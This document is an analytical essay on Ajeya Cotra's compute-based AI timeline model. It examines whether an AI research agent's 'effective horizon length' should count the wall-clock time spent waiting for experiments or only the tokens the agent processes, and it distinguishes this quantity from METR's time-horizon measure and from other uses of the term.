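# Wall-clock delay versus token horizon in effective-horizon estimates for AI research

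## The training-cost formula and its horizon term

Compute-based timeline models forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication, and the totals are so large that forecasters mostly work in powers of ten. Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of this kind as a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One of its inputs, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much a model must do before feedback shows whether a change to it helped. That input is hard to determine for AI research, where an agent may write a page of code and then wait days for an experiment to finish. Counting the wait can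 make the horizon, and therefore the estimated training computation, a hundred times larger.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, splits the forecast into two parts. The first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as a guide to how large the model would have to be. The second estimates when someone could afford that training. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra projects that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The forecast date is the year when that spending can buy the required computation, which shrinks as algorithms improve.

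Cotra treats that year as a proxy. She told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that transformative AI could come sooner if a collection of specialised models did the job together, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or training environments.

She published this work as a draft and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the specific numbers were still changing. Some now look wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a finding that she underestimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow each year. That mistake affects the estimate of how much compute developers can afford. The horizon is part of the estimate of how much compute training requires, so better data on chip prices and budgets would not settle it.

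### The formula

Cotra estimates the requirement as a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of model processing that corresponds to one second of human thought or perception, however long it takes on a clock. Cotra's example, which Epoch AI quotes, is reading. People read about three to four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it needs to read three or four words. A model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time goes through about a thousand subjective seconds. By the same conversion, Cotra puts the 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

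P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. K and α are constants that describe how much data a model of a given size needs, and Cotra estimates them from theory and past training runs. Training uses K × P^α data points. If α is 1, doubling the parameters doubles the data needed; if α is 0.8, it multiplies the data needed by about 1.7.

H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. The formula multiplies FLOP per subjective second by subjective seconds per data point and by the number of data points, so the units cancel to leave FLOP.

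Cotra works through the example of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Learning a game takes people hours, so she sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and P at 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points, and multiplying that by F and H gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The report prints 10¹¹ in place of P in this calculation, but the stated total requires the 3 × 10⁹ parameters assumed just before it.) At her optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $200 million.

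With the other terms held fixed, a tenfold error in H produces a tenfold error in cost. If it takes ten subjective hours of play to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one, training costs two billion dollars, compared with 20 million if six minutes is enough. An error in the parameter count P has a smaller effect because P is raised to a power below one. With F held fixed, ten times the parameters means only about six times the cost. The model assumes that cost is proportional to H, but *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports evidence that the data a model needs do not simply scale with its horizon.

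For a transformative model, Cotra's central value of F is about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Her central value of P is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* simplifies the result to H × 10³⁰ FLOP, so a horizon of one subjective second implies about 10³⁰ FLOP, and a horizon of one subjective day (86,400 seconds) implies nearly 10³⁵.

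### What counts as one data point

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, at some chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to the model, which she calls a perturbation, improved or worsened its performance. She measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is an amount of processing, so converting data into subjective seconds requires only a human rate, such as words read per second.

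She gave Filan four examples of what a single data point might be. A language model guesses the next word and immediately learns how good the guess was. A game-playing model plays ten minutes of StarCraft, a strategy game, and learns whether it won. A person spends an hour on a college mathematics problem and then checks the answer. An animal lives for some years and either reproduces or doesn't, and that whole life is one data point for evolution. The number of data points may be much the same in each case, but the amount of activity needed for each one differs. When each data point takes a long time, the total quickly becomes absurdly large. As AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* points out, a billion video games at ten hours each is ten billion hours of play.

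Task length is only one of the things that raise H. Cotra's definition also covers how rarely a true measure of success arrives, how noisy or biased the stand-ins for it are, chance, and kinds of input that are rare but important. In the interview she separated some of this from the horizon proper. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses will need more images, but it can process them all in parallel because no guess depends on another. When making a pot of coffee, each step depends on the one before, and the result comes only at the end, however clear it is. Adding parallel attempts does not shorten that chain. Designers can shorten it only by inventing rewards for the intermediate steps. Cotra was willing to assume that past training runs already reflected ordinary noise, but she would not assume the same of horizons because they were visibly growing, from about seven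 seconds for the Atari games of 2015 to five to ten minutes for StarCraft and Dota 2 (another strategy game) by 2020.

H is also an average, since most jobs mix skills with different horizons. In Cotra's toy example, a simulated body has to learn to move its limbs and to keep going left for 10,000 steps. The second skill has a horizon of 10,000 steps but requires almost no learning, so nearly all the training data can go to the first, and the average stays close to one step. She thinks real systems may behave somewhat like this. By the report's figures, OpenAI's Dota bot learned to play games of about twenty minutes strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

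How much the averaging lowers the effective horizon depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the long-horizon skills, and nobody has a good way to measure that. If even 1% of the data must go to skills with a horizon of one subjective year, the average can't fall below about three and a half subjective days. Cotra also tried a model in which each timescale, starting with the shortest, takes a fixed share of the remaining data. With timescales from one second to about 32 years, a share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 subjective minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 subjective years.

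None of this is the same as the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tracks, which is an amount of human labour.

### The three ranges, and where research falls

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She splits this span into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand, and treats every tenfold step within a range as equally likely.

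| Horizon | Range in subjective time | Median horizon | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) | about 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 seconds to 1,000,000 seconds (about 1.7 weeks) | about 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1,000,000 seconds to 1,000,000,000 seconds (about 32 years) | about 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

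The report gives the low end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake because that is the median of the medium range, and Epoch AI's summary gives the million seconds shown here. The largest of the three medians is about ten million times the smallest, and almost all of that difference comes from H.

Scientific research appears at both ends of this table. Cotra expects short-horizon training to cover the work of a research assistant: finding citations, summarising papers, writing routine code and catching errors in it. She thinks an "automated scientist/engineer" that could do the hardest parts of research and take in new ideas quickly might need a horizon of subjective months or years. Using such a system to speed up research and development is one of her two routes to a transformative effect.

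She uses a long horizon because she expects developers to need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that then learns in its own, better way. An automated scientist would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and standard training methods are far less efficient than that. Evolution seems to have produced the human ability to learn quickly, and its feedback came once per generation, which took months or years. She therefore takes generation length as a naive default for how long it takes to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. The argument is loose, as she more or less admits, and it would apply just as well to a scientist whose experiments all finished instantly.

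She also gives reasons why the horizon could turn out much shorter. Human experts might reward a promising step before they know how the project ends. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Karnofsky illustrates this in *Forecasting transformative AI* with a model that has practised writing the next good sentence a million times, and may be able to write a whole essay without ever training on one. Cotra expects such methods to take time to develop, and finds it more plausible that they bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

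### An agent that waits for its result

Suppose an AI agent is asked to improve an image classifier. The agent reads the classifier's training code and the record of the last run, writes out some reasoning, changes three settings and launches a new training run. It then has nothing to do until the run finishes. The attempt ends when the agent reads the score.

The agent reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of one. The whole attempt, from opening the code to reading the score, is an episode. The score supplies the reward, the number that the agent's training is designed to increase. (The classifier is also trained, but H concerns the agent's training.) Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the agent's choices earned the reward. The agent made three changes and wrote thousands of tokens but received a single score, which doesn't show whether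 one change helped while another did harm. A simple training method makes everything the agent wrote in a high-scoring episode a little more likely and everything in a low-scoring one a little less likely, so it takes many episodes to tell the useful edits from the useless ones.

Suppose the agent processes 6,000 tokens in an episode and the experiment takes 200,000 seconds of wall-clock time, a bit more than two days. At about three tokens per subjective second, the rate behind Cotra's GPT-3 figure, the agent's processing takes 2,000 subjective seconds, or a little over half an hour. If each episode is one data point, H is 2,000 seconds if we count only the agent's processing and 202,000 seconds if we also count the wait. The shorthand H × 10³⁰ then gives an estimated training compute of 2 × 10³³ FLOP in the first case and about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP in the second. Both values of H fall inside Cotra's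 medium range, so they would have the same label in the table.

The published explanations leave open whether the horizon includes time an agent spends waiting. Cotra defines the horizon by the data the model processes, and she described it to Filan as how long one does things in series before seeing success or failure. By either description, idle time would not count, because an idle agent processes no data and does nothing. But her list of what lengthens a horizon includes the subjective time an action's consequences take to play out, and it is unclear how much subjective time passes for a model that isn't running. Astral Codex Ten, with some hesitation, describes the horizon as how long it takes to learn what reward an action earned, which seems to include the wait. Karnofsky measures a try by the processing power it uses, but illustrates this with tasks that take a second or an hour,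 as if longer tasks always used more processing power.

In Cotra's illustrations, the model's subjective time is mostly longer than the wall-clock time. She imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel while perhaps a few hours pass outside, and she expects that long-horizon training would have to run models much faster than human speed to finish in a reasonable time. She briefly raises the opposite case, noting that for some tasks the agent may need to act only near the start of an episode, after which events take their course until the reward is known. Since she expects the environment to use much less compute than the agent, she thinks this could shorten the effective horizon substantially. The image-classifier agent seems to fit that description, though its environment is itself a training run, which may use a lot of compute. It is unclear whether its H should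 be based on the 2,000 seconds of the agent's own processing or the 202,000 seconds of wall-clock time.

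## Four quantities that "horizon" can refer to

Writers on AI timelines use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities. For the image-classifier agent, these are about two days, 6,000 tokens, perhaps an hour of a person's work, and six actions.

**Waiting time** is the calendar time, in seconds, between an agent's action and the arrival of its result. The classifier agent waits 200,000 seconds from launching the training run to receiving the score. Faster chips would shorten this time even if the agent did the same things.

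**Token horizon** is the number of tokens the model reads and writes between one informative feedback signal and the next. A signal is informative if it helps show whether a change to the model made it better or worse. When the agent opens a file, it sees the contents, but these don't show whether its choices were good, so the count continues until the agent receives its score, for a total of 6,000 tokens.

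**Human task length** is how many hours a skilled person takes to do the task. Someone might need an hour to read the code and choose new settings. The two days of waiting also count unless the person timing the work pauses the timer.

**The number of decisions before feedback** depends on what counts as a decision. In a board game each move is one, but for a language model the unit is a matter of convention. The classifier agent opens two files, changes three settings and launches the run, which is six decisions if each command to the computer counts as one and thousands if each token it writes does.

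### Converting between them

If each feedback signal yields one data point, H is the token horizon divided by the number of tokens in a subjective second. Cotra gives average rates of about 4 words a second for reading, 2.5 for speaking and slightly more than 1 for typing. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so these come to roughly 5, 3 and 1.5 tokens a second. Research agents read a lot of code and output, so 5 tokens per subjective second seems reasonable. A plausible range is 1 to 10. Typing is near the bottom, and the top matches the fastest human reactions, which take about a tenth of a second, if each token counts as one reaction.

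At 5 tokens per subjective second, the classifier agent's 6,000 tokens come to 1,200 subjective seconds, or 20 minutes. The earlier figure of 2,000 seconds used the rate implied by Cotra's GPT-3 example, about three tokens per subjective second, which is roughly the rate if every token is treated as a whole word. Across the full range of rates, H runs from 600 to 6,000 seconds. This tenfold uncertainty is much smaller than the effect of counting the wait, which would multiply the central figure by more than 160.

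The rate cancels if F and H both come from the same model. F is then the FLOP per token times the tokens per subjective second, and H is the token horizon divided by that rate, so F × H is the FLOP per token times the token horizon. Cotra takes F from estimates of the human brain, so the rate still matters in her calculation.

Converting tokens to clock time requires a different rate, the speed at which the model runs. Cotra notes that developers can often choose this speed. At 100 tokens a second, the classifier agent's 6,000 tokens take one minute. That minute is about 0.03% of an episode that lasts more than two days.

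Neither waiting time nor human task length converts into tokens at a fixed rate. The training run could take ten minutes or ten weeks, and the agent would still process 6,000 tokens. A person may think for an hour and write one line, while an agent may write 50 pages of reasoning to reach the same line.

### Why games hid the difference

The systems that Cotra had in mind when she wrote about growing horizons played video games, and in those games the four quantities mostly rise together. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one example, OpenAI Five, the Dota bot mentioned earlier. The game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and the system chooses an action on every fourth frame, which makes 7.5 actions a second and about 20,000 in a game. Each action takes one pass through a network of fixed size (with a copy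 for each of the five characters on the team), so the model's computation rises in proportion to game time. The network reads the state of the game and picks an action 7.5 times a second even when a character has nothing useful to do. The amount of time, the number of decisions and the amount of processing each determined the other two, so nobody needed to decide which of them the horizon measured.

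Cotra's figures for these games depend on that fixed rate. Designers usually make later rewards count for less in training by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step until it arrives. Rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away then have much less influence. Cotra told Filan that the figures of 7 seconds for Atari and 5 to 10 minutes for Dota and StarCraft come from the discount rates in use. For Atari, a common discount factor was 0.99, which gives 100 steps. At one step for every four frames of a 60-frame-per-second game, 100 steps last 6.7 seconds.

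*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300 for Dota. At 7.5 steps a second, 6,300 steps last 14 minutes, and the weight on a reward halves after just under 10 minutes. Cotra's range looks about right if she meant something like the half-life, though her 2020 report put the bot's horizon at only about two minutes.

A discount factor applies per step, so converting it to seconds requires knowing how long each step takes. For the classifier agent, opening a file takes a fraction of a second and launching the training run takes two days, but each counts as one step. The same discount factor could correspond to a minute or a month, depending on which commands the agent issued.

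Even for Dota, game time differed from calendar time. Berner and colleagues ran training games at about half speed so that they could run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. A 45-minute game therefore took about an hour and a half of clock time. It would be odd to double the bot's horizon for this reason, since each game still contained the same 20,000 steps. By Cotra's count, the bot played some 7,000 subjective years of Dota in 180 days of training.

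People also process information at a roughly fixed rate. A researcher's brain works at much the same rate while an experiment runs, even if the researcher is thinking about something else. Using calendar time for a human learner, or for Cotra's evolving animals, therefore does little harm. But calendar time no longer tracks computation when an agent can start a long job and then stop processing altogether.

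### How the ambiguity got into the literature

One reader complained in 2020 that the unit in Cotra's definition kept changing. Cotra defines the horizon as an amount of data, then measures it in subjective seconds, and uses subjective seconds per sample in the formula. The reader guessed that data could be converted to seconds by how long a human brain takes to process it, but thought this was a big assumption to leave unstated. The conversion seems fine for text, apart from uncertainty about reading speeds, but it can't be applied to a wait, because no data arrives.

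Calendar time is more obvious in Pablo Villalobos's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which he wrote while working at Epoch AI. He describes the horizon as the length of the feedback loops involved in learning a task. Balancing a pole on your hand has a loop of under a second, while running a company has "months- or years-long feedback loops", so he puts the company's horizon up to eight orders of magnitude higher. That is about the ratio of a year to a third of a second on the calendar. But if an AI manager wrote one 6,000-token plan and then waited a year for the results, its H would still be 1,200 subjective seconds, only about 4,000 times the pole's. A real manager makes many further decisions during the year, so the true gap is probably somewhere in between, and the length of the year doesn't tell us where. Villalobos himself remarks in the comments that people who learn to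 run a company probably learn much of it from far shorter loops. (He doubts that forecasters can measure horizons well enough to use them.)

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo gives two separate reasons why it is hard to train networks on long tasks. Such tasks take more compute, for which he cites Cotra's model, and they take more real-world time, which limits how much data developers can collect. The classifier agent's two-day wait clearly limits data collection, but whether it also increases the compute needed is disputed.

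### Does the horizon belong to the task or to the training?

Soon after Cotra's report came out, AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed online about what sort of thing has a horizon. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon, which is short because a language model gets feedback on every token it predicts. He suggested that people might also have a short horizon, of about a second, because their brains are constantly updating.

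Shah thought this was a category mistake, because the horizon belongs to the task, whatever algorithm learns it. GPT-3 could handle tasks up to 2,048 tokens long, the most text it could take in at once, and its 300 billion training tokens held roughly 100 million examples of that length. He argued that a forecaster should expect human-level summarising and a human-level personal assistant to arrive at different dates, even if both start from the same training on internet text. Only the horizon term in the formula could plausibly account for the difference.

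Kokotajlo answered with Cotra's definition, which he read as the average number of subjective seconds per sample during training, a quantity that an actual training run has. Shah agreed that the wording fitted this reading. He attributed the wording to the report's assumption that developers train a model directly on one transformative task, which makes the task's horizon and the training average the same. He also agreed that a lot of text prediction followed by a little long-horizon training would have a short average horizon. Their forecasts were closer than one might expect from the argument. Kokotajlo put 50% on short horizons, 20% on medium and 10% on long, and Shah put 30%, 40% and 10%.

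Shah measured GPT-3's tasks in tokens, and on that measure the classifier agent's two-day run adds only the few tokens of output that the agent reads at the end. Shah's view could still seem to support counting the two days, because the run is part of the task however anyone trains the agent, and a person doing the job would also have to wait for it.

Kokotajlo's view more directly supports using the 6,000 tokens, since the model processes that many for each score it receives in training. It also implies that AI research has no single horizon, because developers can change how they give feedback. If they replaced the two-day run with a ten-minute trial, the waiting time would fall by a factor of about 300 and H would not change. If they rewarded the agent separately for each setting it changed, H might fall by two-thirds while every run still took two days.

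Kokotajlo's reading seems to fit the formula better, because the formula adds up the processing done in training. But Shah's worry remains that some tasks are harder to learn than others. If H doesn't capture that difference, another term in the formula has to capture it.

### Two other measures with similar names

METR's "time horizon" is a form of human task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. They assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, ranging from one second to 30 hours. They had skilled people attempt most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Then they ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

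probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The fitted h is the agent's time horizon, the value of t at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes.

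On AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein also stressed that the horizon is the time the tasks take people. In a 2026 note, METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace half the time, and says it is not how long the agent can keep running. When AIs succeed at a task, they are usually much faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

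METR's measure also differs from H, because it describes what a finished model can do, while H describes how much processing each data point took during training. A model could learn almost entirely from next-token prediction, with a tiny H, and still complete tasks that take people hours. METR's number also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues, although the number of tokens an agent needs doesn't depend on who was timed. Their method times whole attempts, so a task's human length presumably includes any time the person spent waiting for a program to finish.

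People confuse the two ideas partly because they use one to explain the other. AI Futures Project uses Cotra's horizon to explain why AIs do worse than people at long tasks in METR's data, but notes in a footnote that her definition differs from its own, which comes more directly from Ngo.

Another "effective horizon" comes from reinforcement learning theory and shares only the name and the letter H. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked why standard algorithms succeed in some game-like environments and fail in others. They imagine a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions, plays randomly m times from the end of each, and keeps the action that leads to the best average score. Their effective horizon combines k and m into one number, roughly how many steps ahead the planner must search to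 find the best next action. In most of the 155 environments they studied, this was far shorter than the full game.

Their quantity is closest to a number of decisions. Doubling H in Cotra's formula doubles the training compute, but their bound on the amount of practice needed grows exponentially with the horizon, so a few extra steps can make a problem infeasible. Putting their numbers into her formula would therefore be a mistake.

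### Three test cases

Three research jobs show how far the quantities can separate. The token counts are invented, but they seem reasonable for current agents.

| | Watching a week-long training run | Tuning a GPU program | Writing a long proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 604,800 seconds | about 1 second | a few seconds |
| Token horizon | about 100,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
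| H at 5 tokens per subjective second | about 5.6 subjective hours | 10 subjective minutes | about 28 subjective hours |
| Decisions, counted as commands | 168 | 1 | 1 |
| Human task length | a few hours of attention, or a week | 8 hours for the whole job | perhaps several weeks |

In the training-run case, the agent checks the run once an hour, reads and writes 600 tokens each time, and learns only at the end whether it managed the run well. Its H depends almost entirely on how often it checks. If it checked every ten minutes, it would process about 600,000 tokens over the week, and H would be close to 34 subjective hours. If it slept until an alarm went off, H might be ten minutes. The wall-clock delay is a week in all three cases. The token horizon would also be much shorter if the hourly readings were good evidence of how well the agent was doing, since it would then get feedback after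 every check.

For the GPU program (code that runs on the graphics chips used to train AI), the agent rewrites a piece of code and immediately sees how fast it runs. In a similar METR task, a skilled person takes about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. The human task length is then nearly 50 times H, because the eight hours include many rounds of changing the code and measuring its speed. This ratio holds only if each measurement is a fair guide to whether the change was worthwhile. Sometimes an edit slows the program down but makes a much faster version possible later. If only the final speed after a hundred edits counted, the token horizon would be 300,000 tokens and H would be nearly 17 subjective hours, but there would still be almost no waiting.

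The proof involves no experiment. The agent reasons for 500,000 tokens, submits its proof and learns within seconds whether a proof checker accepts it. At 100 tokens a second, the whole attempt takes about 83 minutes of clock time, but H is about 28 subjective hours. Measuring this horizon by the clock would give a figure 20 times too low, whereas doing the same for the training run gives one 30 times too high.

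## The argument that waiting adds nothing to the model's training computation

The case for leaving the classifier agent's two-day wait out of H has three premises:

1. The formula counts only the FLOP that the model performs during training.
2. A model that has launched an experiment performs no FLOP until the result comes back.
3. Delay alone does not change how many episodes the model needs.

If all of these are true, a longer wait leaves training computation unchanged, and H should follow the token horizon.

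For an agent that reads and writes text, the formula comes down to a simple product:

Training FLOP = c × T × N

Here c is the FLOP the model performs per token, T is the number of tokens it processes per episode, and N is the number of episodes. Waiting time does not appear, so it can affect training computation only by raising T or N. A small effect on either would not justify counting the wait in full. Suppose a wait ten times as long made the agent process 20% more tokens per episode and need 50% more episodes. Training would then take 1.8 times as much computation, whereas adding the wait to H would make the estimate almost ten times as large.

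Counting the 200,000-second wait at 5 tokens per subjective second gives the training compute for an agent that processes about a million tokens per episode, but the real agent processes only 6,000.

The first premise mostly follows from how Cotra set up the formula. F and H describe the model, and no separate term covers the computation done by its environment. The experiment may take a lot of computation, but the amount depends on what the experiment computes, not on how long the agent waits. A job can sit in a queue for a day without computing anything. Updating the agent's weights after each episode takes further computation, but the training algorithm runs over the same 6,000 tokens whether the episode lasted a minute or a month.

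### Blank frames, coffee and chess by post

A reader of Cotra's draft doubted that training data should grow in proportion to the horizon. Cotra responded with an artificial case where she expected it to, a version of an Atari game or StarCraft with a blank screen or a frame of static inserted between every two normal frames. She predicted that training on this version would need twice as much computation as training on the original game.

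That seems right if the model processes every frame. It needs as many games as before, but each game takes twice as many passes through the network. The horizon implied by the discount factor also doubles, from 100 frames to 200. A designer who used 0.99 per frame has to switch to its square root, about 0.995, to give the same events the same weight in the stretched game.

Now suppose that the game freezes for the same length of time instead, and nobody runs the model during the freeze. Each game takes as long on the clock as it did with the blank frames. But the model makes only as many passes as in the original game, with the same screens and rewards, so training computation returns to its original level. It had doubled because the model was running on blank screens. OpenAI Five similarly did not run its model on about 60,000 of the roughly 80,000 frames in a long game.

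Cotra's coffee example is less clear. One of the steps she listed for Filan is waiting until the coffee boils, but she was explaining how a horizon differs from noise and had no reason to say whether the wait counts towards the horizon.

The answer depends on what the coffee-maker does in the meantime. Imagine a kitchen robot that runs its network four times per subjective second. It needs 90 seconds to walk, fill the pot and pour, and the coffee takes five minutes to boil. If the robot watches the pot the whole time, it makes 1,560 passes and H is 390 subjective seconds. If it shuts down its network until a thermostat wakes it, it makes about 360 passes and H is 90. The coffee is ready at the same moment either way. A slower pot would lengthen the horizon only for the robot that watches. (Watching might still be necessary if the robot has no thermostat and must learn what boiling looks like.)

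Suppose, for example, that a model plays chess by post, making 40 moves, writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and receiving one reply a day. It processes 80,000 tokens per game, so H is about 4.4 subjective hours, but the game lasts 40 days, more than 200 times as long. If the opponent made the same moves but answered at once, the model would read and write the same text, and the result would be the same.

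A simple training method would then make identical changes to the model. For each game, it changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(token)

R is the reward and b is the average reward, so R − b is positive after a better-than-average game. The sum runs over the tokens the model wrote, and each term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The expression contains no measure of time, so if the postal player's games are the same as the fast player's, token for token, the postal player cannot need more of them.

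*Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) calls an environment "synchronous" if it stays as it is until the agent acts. The paper points out that a player's reaction time in chess does not affect how the game ends, which is true if we ignore chess clocks. The classifier agent's experiment is similar, as long as nobody changes the code or data after launch. Its score should be the same whether the run starts immediately or after a day in a queue.

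Human postal players often spend the day analysing the position, and a model could do so too. The extra thinking would make it play better or worse and would add to its token count.

### Computation during the wait

In many agents, the model computes nothing while it waits. *Idleness is Relative* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents on shared hardware, describes agents as alternating between running the model and calling outside tools, during which the model is idle. Other agents keep running the model during the wait to check on their experiments.

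Suppose the classifier agent reads the training log every ten minutes and processes 600 tokens each time. It makes about 333 checks during the wait, which adds 200,000 tokens. This raises H from 20 subjective minutes to more than 11 subjective hours. That is about a fifth of the figure that counts the whole wait, because the agent averages one token per second of waiting and the larger figure assumes five tokens per second.

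A longer wait raises training computation for this agent, but the developer decides how often the agent checks, and the token horizon already includes whatever the agent reads.

Checking on a run can be worthwhile if the agent can act on what it sees. Researchers often model long-lasting actions with semi-Markov decision processes, which let actions take varying amounts of time. In earlier continuous-time versions, the agent could choose a new action only when the state of its environment changed. *A sojourn-based approach to semi-Markov Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lets the agent choose during the wait, based on how long the current state has lasted. A research agent could then cancel a run that has gone too long without improving. Checking would use extra tokens but might save a lot of computation.

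Some environments also keep changing while the agent is computing. Travnik and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that moved towards an egg. A learning program had to stop the arm when a person pressed a button. The standard program finished learning from its previous step before it acted on the button press, while a reordered version acted first and learned afterwards. The researchers added a 50-millisecond delay to both to imitate a slower learning step. Over 80 attempts with each program, the standard one failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one.

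Both programs performed the same kinds of computation in a different order, so timing affected the outcome even though the amount of processing stayed the same. This resembles an agent supervising a live training run more than one waiting for a final score, because a live run can go wrong while the agent is still reading the last log. The supervising agent may need to check more often, which would raise its token horizon.

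A wait can also force the model to process old text again. When a language model reads a token, it computes intermediate values that it will need for later tokens, and the software running the model stores them in a "key-value cache" to avoid recomputing them. Memory is limited, so the software may delete a waiting agent's cache to make room for other users. The system must then recompute the missing values when it needs that text again, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

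Suppose the classifier agent has processed 5,900 of its 6,000 tokens when it launches the run. If the cache is gone two days later, the model has to process those tokens again before it can read the score. This brings the total to 11,900 tokens and raises H from 1,200 to 2,380 subjective seconds. A ten-week wait would have the same effect, because the model rereads its context only once, when it resumes.

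| What the agent does during the wait | H with a 200,000-second wait | H with a 2,000,000-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stays idle and keeps its cache | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Stays idle and loses its cache | 2,380 | 2,380 |
| Checks the log every ten minutes and keeps its cache | about 41,000 | about 401,000 |
| Figure from counting the whole wait | about 201,000 | about 2,001,000 |

Rereading adds much more computation when an agent waits many times. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens before each of 20 experiments and loses its cache every time, it rereads 5,000 tokens after the first experiment, 10,000 after the second and 100,000 after the last. In total, it rereads 1.05 million tokens and writes 100,000, so it processes 11.5 times as many tokens as it would if the cache lasted. Training computation would rise by a smaller factor, because the weight update needs to run over the text only once.

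The worst case combines frequent checks with a lost cache. If the agent that reads its log every ten minutes had to reread everything at each check, it would process about 35 million tokens during a two-day run, 35 times the calendar figure. A sensible developer would delete old log readings or make the agent check less often, but the example shows that H can exceed the calendar figure.

How long a cache lasts depends only loosely on elapsed time. *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026) tested one system by sending it a request, then some unrelated requests, and then a follow-up to the first. The system could still reuse the stored values after six unrelated requests, but not after seven. A cache might therefore last through a long experiment if the machine receives few other requests, but be lost during a short one if it receives many.

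Developers also decide how long to keep the cache. *SAGA* (2026) sets a time limit that, by default, covers 95% of the expected durations for each type of tool call, and shortens it when memory runs low. *Continuum* (2025) uses records of past calls to weigh the benefit of keeping a cache against the memory it takes up. Holding scarce memory for two days to avoid rereading 5,900 tokens would probably not be worth it, though the software can sometimes move the cached values to cheaper memory instead. *CacheWise* (2026) describes a problem that can arise even with short waits, in which servers repeatedly delete and restore the same values because they are running several long coding sessions at once.

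### Whether a longer wait requires more episodes

The postal chess player doesn't need extra games to learn, because nothing relevant happens between moves. A lot can happen during a two-day experiment, which can make it harder to tell which action produced the result.

Suppose four other agents edit the classifier's training data while the run is using it, and each independently adds as much variance to the score as there was before. The total variance is then five times as large, and because the number of episodes needed to detect a given improvement is proportional to the variance, the agent needs about five times as many. A longer wait leaves more time for such edits. But if the agent copies the data at launch, the extra variance disappears even though the wait is still two days. The number of episodes therefore depends on what happens during the wait, and the length of the wait is at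 best a rough guide to that.

The agent might also run other experiments of its own. If it starts ten experiments in a row and each takes 6,000 tokens, it will have processed another 54,000 tokens by the time the first score arrives. Those tokens belong to the other nine experiments, which will produce their own scores, so the average is still 6,000 tokens per score. This works only if the agent, or the training algorithm, can match each score to the right experiment. A label is enough when the experiments are separate, but it may be impossible to tell how much each one contributed if they all change the same model.

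*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* also links the difficulty to the number of steps, using agents that learn Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. With more steps, an agent has more chances to make a mistake, and it is harder to tell which earlier decisions led to success or failure. Training became more stable when the researchers bundled several steps into one action or divided the goal into subgoals. Launching an experiment and waiting for it is one step, however long the experiment takes. How quickly the number of training examples grows with the number of steps is a separate question.

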